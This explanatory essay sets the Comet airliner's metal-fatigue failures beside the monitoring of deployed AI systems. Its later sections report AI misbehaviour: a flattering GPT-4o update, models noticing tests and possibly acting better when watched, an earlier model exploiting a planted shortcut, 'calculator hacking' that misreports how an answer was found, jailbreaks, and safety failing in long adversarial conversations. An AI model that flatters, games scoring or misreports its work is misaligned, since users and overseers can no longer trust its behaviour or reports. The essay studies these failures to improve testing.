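# The Comet fatigue failures and the monitoring of AI systems after deployment

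## The Comet accidents and the basic terms

On 2 May 1952 the de Havilland Comet, a British airliner with four jet engines, became the first jet aircraft to enter scheduled passenger service. Within two years, three Comets broke up in flight, killing 99 people. A public inquiry traced one of those accidents, near the Italian island of Elba, to metal fatigue in the pressure cabin. This weakness grew with every flight, and neither the maker's tests nor routine maintenance had revealed it.

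Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) seem to face a similar problem. They test a system before release, but some of its faults appear only once people are using it. The aviation industry has worked for some seventy years on finding hidden faults in machines already in service, so its practices are an obvious place to look for methods. But an aircraft is a metal structure, while many AI systems are, at their core, large sets of numbers that a computer has fitted to data. Whether these practices would work for AI depends on the details of both, starting with what happened to the Comet.

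### The aircraft and the organisations around it

The de Havilland Aircraft Company designed and built the Comet, and British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) owned and operated it. The Air Registration Board set the technical requirements for British civil aircraft and advised the responsible minister on certificates of airworthiness, which permit an aircraft to carry passengers. The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre at Farnborough, carried out the technical investigation after the accidents.

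De Havilland began designing the Comet in September 1946. For jet engines to be economical, the aircraft had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice the height of the airliners then in service, and its structure had to be as light as possible. The company relied on well-established design methods, but the court of inquiry wrote in the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955) that it was also "going outside the range of previous experience".

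This mattered most in the cabin. People cannot breathe normally at 40,000 feet, so the Comet kept its cabin air at the pressure found at 8,000 feet. The normal difference between the pressure inside and outside the cabin is called the working pressure, written P. On the Comet it was 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50 per cent more than in other airliners of the time. At that pressure, each square yard of cabin wall takes an outward push of about 10,700 pounds, or nearly five tonnes. The push builds up as the aircraft climbs and disappears as it descends. One such pressurisation and release is called a pressure cycle and corresponds to one pressurised flight. De Havilland expected the cabin to last for about 10,000 cycles, or ten years of service.

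### The three losses

The first break-up happened on 2 May 1953, a year to the day after the Comet's first passenger service. Comet G-ALYV left Calcutta for Delhi, met a severe thunderstorm and broke up six minutes after take-off, killing all 43 people on board. An Indian court of inquiry reported later that month that the structure had failed under excessive stress, caused either by severe gusts or by the pilot over-controlling or losing control of the aircraft in the storm.

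The accident off Elba was harder to explain. Comet G-ALYP, which had opened the service in 1952, left Rome for London on the morning of 10 January 1954 in good weather. About twenty minutes later, as it approached 27,000 feet, a radio message from its crew to another BOAC aircraft stopped in mid-sentence. Witnesses on Elba saw wreckage fall into the sea in flames. All 29 passengers and six crew died. The aircraft's papers showed no sign of trouble. Its certificate of airworthiness was valid, maintenance staff had inspected it on schedule, and it had flown only 40 hours since its last certificate of maintenance. It had made 1,290 pressurised flights, about an eighth of the number de Havilland expected of the cabin.

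BOAC took its Comets out of service, modified them against every cause its committee of engineers and officials could think of, and resumed flights on 23 March without knowing what had happened. On the evening of 8 April, Comet G-ALYY left Rome for Cairo on charter to South African Airways. It broke up at or near the top of its climb to 35,000 feet and fell into the sea south of Naples, killing all 14 passengers and seven crew. The aircraft had made only 900 pressurised flights.

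BOAC stopped all Comet services at once. On 12 April a junior minister told the House of Commons that the government had withdrawn the certificate of airworthiness from every Comet. According to Hansard (1954), the official record of Parliament, he also promised a public inquiry into both Mediterranean accidents and a "major national research project" to find the cause. He added that the sea off Naples, at 520 fathoms (about 950 metres), was too deep for salvage. The depth limited what anyone could later prove about the second accident.

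### Fatigue and stress concentration

Fatigue is the failure of a material under a load that is applied and removed many times, even though the material could bear a larger steady load. Bending a paper clip back and forth until it snaps is a crude example. Stress is the force per unit area inside the material. The three technical assessors who sat with the inquiry's chairman, Lord Cohen, explained the general rule in a note to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report. The closer the stress in each cycle comes to the level that would break the material in a single loading, the fewer cycles the material will survive. Some materials, steel in particular, can bear a low enough stress indefinitely, but aluminium alloys, including the one used for the Comet's skin, generally cannot.

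Fatigue was already known in 1954. *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, dates the first publication on fatigue to 1837 and cites railway failures in the 1840s. But engineers lacked good ways to analyse and test a design's resistance to fatigue. They were also most familiar with fatigue that sets in after many thousands or millions of cycles. Failure after a few thousand cycles was rare, and the assessors noted that its symptoms were less familiar and less specific.

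Stress concentrated around holes in the cabin skin shortened the Comet's life. The skin of a pressurised cabin is in tension, like that of a balloon. Where the designer cuts an opening for a window, door or hatch, the tension that the missing metal would have carried passes around the edge and is highest at the corners. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case history from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, defines a stress concentration as a very localised area of much higher stress than its surroundings. Tight corners raise the stress more than smooth curves do, and a rivet or bolt hole close to the corner raises it further. The Royal Aircraft Establishment later estimated that the skin at one Comet window corner carried about 43,000 pounds per square inch in normal flight, compared with the metal's breaking strength of about 65,000.

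### What the inquiry proved and what it inferred

Lord Cohen reported on 1 February 1955. He concluded firmly that the Elba accident was caused by "structural failure of the pressure cabin brought about by fatigue". By the end of August 1954 the Royal Navy and its helpers had raised about 70 per cent of the aircraft by weight. Paint marks and scratches on the wings matched pieces of the cabin wall. Their pattern made sense only if the wings had been whole when those pieces struck them, which meant that the cabin had burst first.

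The first fracture was in the roof, where two small windows covered the aerials of the Comet's automatic direction finder, a radio navigation aid. An Italian fishing boat trawled up the panel containing the windows, and investigators established that the skin had split near the rear one. Cohen thought the split had probably begun at a bolt hole near one corner of that window, where experts found signs of fatigue. The only other candidate was the opposite corner, which had a small crack from the aircraft's manufacture but no identifiable fatigue. He considered the fundamental cause to be the general level of stress around the cut-outs, which was too high for a long life, so he did not need to choose between the two corners. The design produced that stress, and because every structure has small flaws, one of them was likely to start a crack eventually.

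The Elba aircraft failed at an aerial window, and a third Comet, which investigators tested in a water tank at Farnborough, failed at an escape hatch. The squarish shape of these openings was part of the problem, but as Aerossurance points out, they were not the square passenger windows blamed in a popular version of the story.

Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer and an expert witness, accepted that the cabin had burst but was not entirely satisfied that fatigue was the reason. The Farnborough cabin had lasted about 3,000 flights. If that was a fair average, Tye thought it unlikely that two other Comets would both fail at around 1,000. But he could suggest no other cause, and he told the court that if investigators became completely confident that they had eliminated every alternative, fatigue would go from a possible cause to the most probable one. Cohen adopted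 that reasoning. The Elba verdict therefore rests partly on marks in the metal and partly on elimination, and combining them does not weaken it.

After the Naples accident, searchers recovered bodies, some seats and a little floating wreckage, but no part of the structure that could show where the aircraft had failed. The Royal Aircraft Establishment said that it could form no definite opinion, but that the Elba explanation appeared to apply. Cohen agreed that he could give "no positive answer". He called it "at least possible" that the cause was the same, because the two aircraft had failed in similar weather, at about the same height and at about the same interval after leaving Rome, and the injuries to the dead were consistent with a burst cabin. He also declined to rule out a contribution from other defects found in the Comet, including poor resistance to fatigue in the wing. The minister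 repeated the cautious wording to Parliament two weeks later (Hansard, 1955). Later accounts tend to be less cautious. According to the FAA history, investigators concluded that the cause was "most likely the same". That may well be true, but it is inferred from the evidence of the Elba aircraft.

The Indian court blamed the storm for the Calcutta crash, and the official explanation has never changed. In March 1954 the Air Safety Board, which advised the minister, wrote that it could not exclude a cause common to Calcutta and Elba. Cohen considered the matter after the fatigue finding and saw "no sufficient reason for doubting" the Indian court. The Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks*, a catalogue entry for the surviving piece of roof, describes the Elba aircraft as the second Comet to crash from metal fatigue, but neither court of inquiry found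 that an earlier one had.

### Learned systems and their monitoring

A learned system is an AI system whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The language models behind chatbots are the most familiar kind. During training, a computer runs the model on an enormous number of examples, scores the output, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the public release of model weights, describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour and capture what it has learned.

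Deployment means putting such a system into use. The weights usually stay fixed from then on, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes, unless the developer has arranged for the model to keep learning. The deployed system can also contain parts other than weights, such as the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer gives the model in ordinary language.

In-service monitoring means collecting evidence about a system while it is in use and acting on that evidence. The evidence can come from inspecting the system, watching how it behaves, or reports by the people it affects. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, uses similar definitions. It counts a system as deployed once it is in at least partial working operation, so a limited trial in live use would qualify,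 and its definition of monitoring covers any type of measurement. It also explains that testing before release is not enough, because most of it takes place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and because the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions.

For example, on 25 April 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT then used. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well on the company's standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. A few expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test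 for flattery in its release process and went ahead. After two days of early use and user feedback, the fault was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

Test results reassured the makers of both the Comet and the GPT-4o update, and the faults came to light in service. However, the Comet's cabin was sound enough on its first flight and became dangerous over hundreds of pressure cycles, while the GPT-4o update had its fault from the day of release. Investigators at Farnborough could examine a piece of the Comet's roof and find fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole. OpenAI's staff had no equivalent part to examine and recognised their fault from the way the model behaved with users.

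The question for AI is which of aviation's methods for finding hidden faults in service depend on having something physical to inspect. Some do, since an inspector looking for a crack needs a metal panel to examine. Others, such as collecting incident reports or grounding a whole aircraft type, seem to need only good records and someone with the authority to act on them.

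## Why the Comet passed its tests

A test can predict how a machine will perform in service only if it resembles service closely enough. Engineers call such a test representative, and it has to meet four conditions. The tested article must be the same as the one that enters service. It must carry the same loads, and carry them at least as many times as it will in service. The result must also leave a margin for variation, because parts built to the same drawings do not all last equally long. De Havilland tested the Comet's cabin harder than any authority required, but none of its tests met all four conditions.

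According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report, the company's engineers accepted that a laboratory can seldom reproduce service conditions completely, and that they had to check each test result against calculation and experience. But they could learn little from either about the corners of the Comet's windows.

### Proof tests at twice the working pressure

British and international rules required a cabin to withstand 1.33 times its working pressure (P) without permanent deformation. They also set a design pressure of 2 P, at which the material could be about to break. De Havilland designed the Comet for 2.5 P and tested its cabin to 2 P, or about 16.5 pounds per square inch. This was a proof test, which shows strength by applying a load above the working load once or a few times.

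The company chose such a high pressure for two reasons. Windows, doors and hatches had failed on other aircraft, and it wanted a wide margin against such failures. It also believed, as did the Air Registration Board and other experts, that a cabin undamaged at 2 P would not fail from fatigue at P. This was plausible, because a cabin that can bear 2 P seems never to be loaded beyond half its strength in service, which ought to give it a long life. But a fatigue crack starts at a point, and the stress at one point beside a window can be very high without the whole cabin bursting at 2 P.

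De Havilland built two test sections of the cabin, not a complete one. The front section was 26 feet long and ran from the nose almost to the wing, with typical windows, hatches and a door. The company pressurised it about 30 times to between P and 2 P, and another 2,000 times to slightly more than P. These tests were meant to show that the cabin could hold pressure safely, not to measure its fatigue life, but the good results added to the designers' confidence. Their confidence also grew when separate window panels, about three feet square, withstood nearly 20 pounds per square inch.

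Proof tests on the two aircraft did not reveal the danger either. On 11 November 1953, after a repair to the passenger door, engineers tested the Elba aircraft's cabin at 11 pounds per square inch (1.33 P). The Naples aircraft went through the same test on 15 February 1954. Both returned to service and broke up within about two months. A proof test shows that a cabin is strong enough when it is tested, but a fatigue crack too short to cause failure at 1.33 P can keep growing afterwards.

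### The life test of 1953

A life test repeats the working load until the structure fails, to show how long it lasts. By 1951 aircraft makers had accepted that wings needed such tests, because turbulence had broken the wings of some transport aircraft unexpectedly early. Cabins seemed less at risk because they go through only one pressure cycle per flight, whereas gusts load a wing many times.

De Havilland first encountered the question around the middle of 1952, through its chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, who sat on a government committee on military transports. Draft military rules that October called for 10,000 cycles. In June 1953 the Air Registration Board proposed 15,000 cycles for civil aircraft, at a pressure somewhat above P. The number of cycles was meant to cover an aircraft's working life, and the extra pressure to allow for differences between cabins.

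The company began its own life test in July 1953, when no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights. It applied the working pressure about 16,000 times to the front section left over from the proof tests. By September the section had withstood 18,000 applications, evidently including the earlier 2,000. Then the skin failed in fatigue at the corner of a window, where a crack had started from a small defect. This was the weak place in the design, but 18,000 cycles was nearly twice the 10,000 that de Havilland expected of a cabin in service, and more than 20 times what any Comet had flown, so the company concluded that the cabin had an ample safety margin.

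After the Elba accident, de Havilland's designers still thought the 18,000 test cycles had removed any doubt about the cabin, and the committee that reviewed possible causes looked for fatigue mainly in the wing. Because it created false confidence in the cabin, the unrepresentative test may have been worse in this respect than no test at all.

### The water-tank test

On 18 April 1954, ten days after the Naples accident, Sir Arnold Hall, the director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, decided to put a whole cabin through a life test. The aircraft was G-ALYU, a BOAC Comet that had made 1,230 pressurised flights. Engineers enclosed its fuselage in a tank, filled the tank and the cabin with water, and pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure.

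Water hardly compresses, so a cabin that bursts under water tears open fairly gently, and staff can see where the tear began, repair it and continue the test. If the cabin had been pressurised with air, the burst would have matched the explosion of a 500-pound bomb and probably destroyed the evidence. The water outside the cabin also balanced the weight of the water inside, which would otherwise have strained the structure in a way that flight does not.

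Testing began in early June. Each simulated flight consisted of one pressure cycle and varying forces that bent the wings as gusts would. About every 1,000 flights, the team also ran a proof test to 1.33 P. After 1,830 simulated flights, which brought the total to 3,060, the cabin split at the corner of an escape-hatch window. This happened during a proof test, but the inquiry considered that unimportant because a few more ordinary cycles would have had much the same result. Algae in the water had stained part of the broken edge, which showed that the crack had been open for several cycles before the cabin split.

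The tank could not reproduce engine vibration, irregular airflow over the skin or the loads of take-off and landing, all of which add to fatigue. P. B. Walker, the head of the Establishment's structures department, suggested that 3,060 flights in the tank might correspond to about 2,500 in service. The test therefore somewhat overstated the cabin's life, but the engineers knew this and could roughly estimate by how much. Its great advantage over the 1953 test was that it used G-ALYU, a complete aircraft from the airline's fleet that had never been pressurised beyond 1.33 P.

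### Why one cabin lasted six times as long as the other

After repairing the first break, the Farnborough team fixed strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, close to the window corners. From the readings, it estimated a stress of about 43,000 pounds per square inch at the edge of the skin. De Havilland doubted this figure, partly because the team had to extrapolate from the gauges to the edge. Its stronger objection was that a stress of 43,000 at P implied 86,000 at 2 P, about 30 per cent more than the metal's breaking strength, yet the test section had survived 2 P.

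This alloy can stretch before it breaks. At low stress it is elastic, meaning it lengthens under load and then returns to its original size. Above a certain stress it stretches permanently. As the pressure in the test section approached 2 P, most of the skin stayed elastic, but the metal at the window corners passed that limit and stretched slightly, so the stress there never reached 86,000.

When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin shrank back to its original size and squeezed the small areas that had grown longer, though the change was too small to see. The next time the cabin reached P, the tension at the corners first had to cancel this compression. The peak stress was therefore much lower than in a new cabin, and each cycle did less damage. The FAA calls this process cold-working and points out that no production Comet had been pressurized to 2 P, so none had benefited from it.

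De Havilland had thus strengthened the corners of its specimen in the proof test and then measured the life of the strengthened specimen. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report gives two different counts of these overloads: some 30 applications between P and 2 P in one passage, and two at 2 P and nearly 20 at lower levels in another. The difference hardly matters, since most of the stretching happens the first time the pressure gets that high.

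It is less certain how much of the gap this explains. The inquiry had no doubt that pre-loading explained at least part of it, but said that there could be no direct proof. The FAA is more confident and attributes the specimen's long life "in large part" to pre-loading. The front section also differed from a complete cabin in other ways. It lacked some windows, and a stiff bulkhead closed its open end, rather near the windows that mattered. The bulkhead must have altered the stresses around those windows, but the inquiry's technical assessors could not tell whether it made the section stronger or weaker. Luck may also have contributed, because the lives of nominally identical cabins can vary by nine to one or more, and a margin of 1.8 over the planned life was small compared with that variation.

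The inquiry also heard a long argument about two stress figures. De Havilland had calculated 28,000 pounds per square inch near the window corners, or 43 per cent of the breaking strength. The Farnborough team put the stress in flight at 45,700, or 70 per cent, of which 43,000 came from pressure and 2,700 from other known loads. Both figures could be correct, and the assessors called a direct comparison misleading. The company's figure was an average over a width of two or three inches, for pressure alone, and was meant for designing a test specimen. The Farnborough figure was the peak at a single point on the edge.

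For fatigue, however, the peak stress matters most, because that is where a crack starts. Hall's calculations, which used the known theory of stress around openings in a pressurised shell, supported the higher estimate. The assessors concluded that the stress at the edge was probably over 40,000, far more than de Havilland had suspected.

### Why the inquiry blamed no one

Lord Cohen found that no party's wrongful act or negligence had caused the Elba accident. He judged the company by what was known at the time. Its design methods followed good engineering practice, and the regulator also believed that a test to 2 P covered fatigue. The company had made little use of strain gauges and had not tried to calculate the exact stress at the corners. It considered the available methods of calculation unreliable and relied on tests instead, which Cohen thought was a fair choice.

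The pre-loading was harder to excuse, because Harper told the inquiry he had known it might lengthen the specimen's life. He had thought the test result exceeded the age of any Comet by so much that the effect could not matter in the near future. Cohen accepted this as reasonable given what was known at the time. The figures support Harper's view of the near future, since the oldest aircraft had made about 800 flights and pre-loading would have had to multiply the specimen's life by more than 20 to put the fleet in immediate danger. But a factor of two was enough to eliminate the safety margin over a cabin's planned life of 10,000 flights.

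In hindsight, the FAA calls the reuse of the specimen "the significant misstep". From 1956, British rules required a life test on a complete cabin that had not been through strength tests. The FAA's criticism is compatible with Cohen's verdict on whether de Havilland had been negligent, because a test can be badly flawed without anyone having been careless.

### The same model, but not the same product

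AI developers also test their models before release, and they publish many of the results in reports called system cards. Developers have an advantage over aircraft makers in testing the same article that goes into use, because they can copy a model's weights exactly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company evaluated the final versions unless it specified otherwise. Running a test also does not alter a model's weights, whereas a pressure of 2 P altered the Comet's metal.

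But the weights are only part of the product people use. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and computer security. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos for vetted users. Anthropic also found that safety instructions in its chatbot's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A test result may therefore be wrong for a product if it came from testing the weights alone or a different product.

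Sometimes testers deliberately use conditions that differ from those in service. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested the model's responses to harmful requests without the safeguards that surround it in use. This should make the results pessimistic, and that bias is easier to allow for than the effect of the bulkhead in the Comet tests, which nobody could determine.

The nearest equivalent to pre-loading is training a model on prompts like those in a later test, which may make it do better on the test than elsewhere. OpenAI guarded against this when it tested Astra with fixed sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Half of the prompts in each set came from an attacking model that had not supplied any training data. The parallel with the Comet is imperfect because the public receives the same trained weights that the developer tested.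 The problem is instead that the test prompts are too similar to the training prompts to predict how the model will behave on new ones.

The loads on a model are the tasks, documents and tools that people give it. Developers often choose test prompts for their difficulty. OpenAI built one group of Astra's tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. Like de Havilland's test to 2 P, such tests show performance under severe conditions but are a poor guide to how often failures will occur in ordinary use.

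### Models that recognise a test

Aluminium behaves the same way in a laboratory as in flight. A language model's output depends on its input, which can contain signs that the model is being tested. If the model behaves better when it recognises those signs, even well-chosen test prompts will give too favourable a result.

Models' awareness of being tested has already made some results unusable. Before releasing Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, Anthropic ran a set of invented scenarios meant to tempt the model into blackmail, murder or framing someone for a crime. The model often wrote that it appeared to be in a test. Anthropic withheld the full results because it did not trust them to represent real situations, according to the system card, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025). In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that awareness of being evaluated had already influenced the results of tests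 of model behaviour.

Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Patterns in the model's internal activity also appeared largely to separate tests from real use. Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour, but considered the trend worth watching closely.

One of the main tests of GPT-6 Astra shows why such results are hard to interpret. OpenAI planted a shortcut in the software that ran a set of difficult hacking exercises. Astra never tried to use it, whereas its predecessor did in most cases. A critic on the forum LessWrong objected that the set-up was contrived and easy to recognise as a test (*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, 2026). In at least half of the runs, Astra's written reasoning discussed how the model would be graded. This weakens the test as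 evidence that Astra would not take the shortcut in real work, though it does not prove that it would.

OpenAI has also measured how far tests differ from real use in this respect. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared three kinds of material from the model GPT-5.2: real ChatGPT conversations, simulated ones built from real conversations, and standard tests. They gave each complete record to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether the record came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about grading or oversight. The table includes tests for scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims, and for reward hacking, where it exploits a scoring flaw instead of doing the task.

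| Material | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions a safety evaluation | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated from real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

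The model easily distinguished standard tests from real use, mostly by obvious features of format such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the chatbot or wanting help with schoolwork.

The first column measures what the model can tell when asked, not whether it was thinking about the matter during the task. The other two columns come closer to measuring that, but they count only the awareness that the model writes down, so they are probably best read as minimum figures.

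### Tests built from real conversations

The simulated conversations in the table come from a method that OpenAI calls deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, after removing information that identifies the users. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders look for known kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how common each is, while a separate search looks for new kinds. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real use and compare the results with the forecast.

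This is much closer to a representative test. The prompts come from real users in roughly the proportions in which they occur, and carry few signs that they are part of a test. But the sample covers only ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and leaves out business accounts and conversations with attached files.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from four models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or a fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts were right in 7 of 13, about the same as chance. The simulation's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about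 7.

A stricter trial used GPT-5.4. The researchers registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before the model's release in March 2026. They revised the forecasts afterwards, but before looking at the data that would test them. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. In the 11 categories where rates had changed substantially, the simulation had the smaller error in 8. These cases matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model, but the result is less impressive than the comparison with difficult prompts.

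The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mostly to the test set-up, which did not run the model in quite the same way as the live product. Changes in what users asked mattered less. If the set-up had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. As with the Comet's bulkhead, an apparently minor feature of the test rig had distorted the result.

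Matching the product is harder for agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and a developer cannot safily let an unreleased model do this on live systems. Engineers at Farnborough used water instead of air for a similar reason, to keep a failure from doing real damage. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a third model shown a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time and records of earlier tool use, the figure rose to 49.5 per cent, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

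By September 2026, OpenAI was using simulation as evidence for a release. According to its system card, OpenAI found about half as many signs of more serious misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra as in its predecessor across more than 54,000 simulated programming tasks. The tasks came from the company's own staff, so the results are better evidence of how the model behaves in that kind of work than of how it behaves when the public uses it.

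Outside evaluators do not have such data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) proposed public collections of conversations as a substitute. In the trials by Williams and colleagues, forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from one such collection, dating from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. That is accurate enough to rank some risks, but not to confirm a developer's forecast closely.

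A margin for variation is also needed for AI models. Exact copies of a model do not differ as aircraft do, but their use varies. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour changed more during the life of one model than between one model and the next. Adjustments to the system prompt may explain some of this. A developer that wants to keep a fault below a certain rate would still need a forecast well below that rate, to allow for both changing use and errors in the simulation.

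Repetition is the hardest condition for a simulation to meet. OpenAI says that the method, as tested, cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it still uses difficult prompts and deliberate attacks to look for rarer dangers. These searches depend on someone thinking of the danger beforehand. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) warns that some failures will be "unknown unknowns", which nobody thought to test for. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but it would occur about ten times in a service that handled 100 million.

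## Whether a learned system can wear out

Repeated flights weakened the Comet's cabin until it burst. Operators may also discover a fault in an AI system only after months of use, but the delay does not mean that use caused the fault. A machine that passed its tests can fail later for at least four reasons, and each needs a different kind of monitoring.

### Four reasons for a late failure

Fatigue damage, like that in the Comet's cabin, accumulates with use, so the risk of failure rises with each flight. Engineers therefore inspect the structure after set numbers of flights. The closest candidate for this kind of wear in AI is an assistant that keeps notes on its user and loses a few details each time it rewrites them.

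A latent defect is a fault that is present from the start but becomes apparent only under certain conditions or after a certain time. The Comet had one in its wing. If the pilot raised the nose too far during take-off, the wing lost lift and the aircraft could not climb away. This caused accidents at Rome in October 1952 and at Karachi in March 1953, where 11 people died, and the same fault could have caused an accident on any Comet's first flight. In a language model, the equivalent is a jailbreak that would work on the day of release but is not tried for a year. Finding such faults takes a wide search for triggers, repeated whenever people start using the system in new ways.

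Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the right answers to them, that makes an unchanged system perform differently. Many aircraft carry a table of the angle between magnetic and true north. The Earth's magnetic field shifts, so the table becomes inaccurate even if the aircraft never leaves its hangar. A model that predicts flight delays goes out of date in a similar way when airlines change their timetables. Monitoring for drift means comparing the system's inputs and results with current conditions. Rao and colleagues list such monitoring among the barriers practitioners face.

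An update can also introduce a fault. In 1978 a Boeing team repaired the rear pressure bulkhead of a Japan Airlines 747 and joined part of it with one row of rivets where the plan required two. The bulkhead failed in 1985, and 520 people died. In AI, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model's responses too flattering. The appropriate check is to compare the system with its previous version after every change.

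People easily mistake an update for ageing. In 2023 a study found that a later version of GPT-4 did worse on some tasks than an earlier one, and journalists asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou of Stanford University considered both the question and the answer "yes" too simple. The later version seemed slightly better at a visual reasoning problem.

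The causes can also combine. The 747's bulkhead failed because of a bad repair followed by seven years of pressure cycles. In the Comet, the high stress around the cut-outs was a latent defect, and fatigue turned it into a fracture.

### The argument from fixed weights

There is a short argument that learned systems cannot suffer fatigue:

1. Fatigue needs a state that use changes.
2. The weights of a released model do not change with use.
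3. So when the model fails, the cause lies in its inputs, its surroundings or an update.

The first premise, that a machine unchanged by use is no more dangerous on its next use than on its first, is hard to dispute. The second premise holds for most released models, because a computer reads the weights to produce a reply and does not write to them. The chips do wear out, but the operator can load the same weights onto new ones. Engineers can confirm that the weights are unchanged by comparing the file with the original, bit by bit.

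*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), a well-known study, seems to contradict the conclusion. It reported "AI aging" in 91 per cent of 128 cases. Each case paired one of four standard types of model with one of 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays or share prices. The researchers trained a model on one year of data, tested it on data from a later date, and divided its squared error by its error at the time of training. They repeated this for many starting dates and intervals.

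The study defined age as the time since training. Nobody used the model during that time, so the study did not measure wear. The model did not change, so its average error could rise only if there was drift, meaning that the later data differed from the earlier data in a way that affected the model's accuracy.

Vela and colleagues argued that drift could not be the whole explanation, because they had left out data with abrupt changes and different models aged differently on the same data. On one weather series, for example, a linear model stayed accurate while a neural network began to fail after about a year. But the neural network could equally have been more sensitive to small changes in the weather data. Some of the errors also rose and fell on a 365-day cycle, which suggests a seasonal influence from outside. Even so, a developer cannot tell from the size of the drift alone how much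 a given model will degrade.

More recent work on ageing examines the text and records that a system accumulates while it runs. The argument is weakest here because its second premise concerns only the weights, whereas people use whole systems, and use can change the other parts.

### Safeguards in long conversations

A language model writes each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Each exchange therefore changes the input for the next reply, even though the model's weights stay fixed.

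OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For instance, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates the safeguards. It is more accurate to say that the training has less influence on the reply as other text builds up. "Degrade" suggests damage to the model, but the weights are the same and a new conversation starts without that text.

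Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured such a decline in three models with publicly available weights. They started each conversation with one of two harmful requests, for specialised medical advice or for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pressing for an answer, and a separate model labelled every reply safe or unsafe. For short conversations, they generated two alternatives at every turn and followed every branch. For long ones, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and request. The table gives the share of replies labelled safe.

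| Model | Request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

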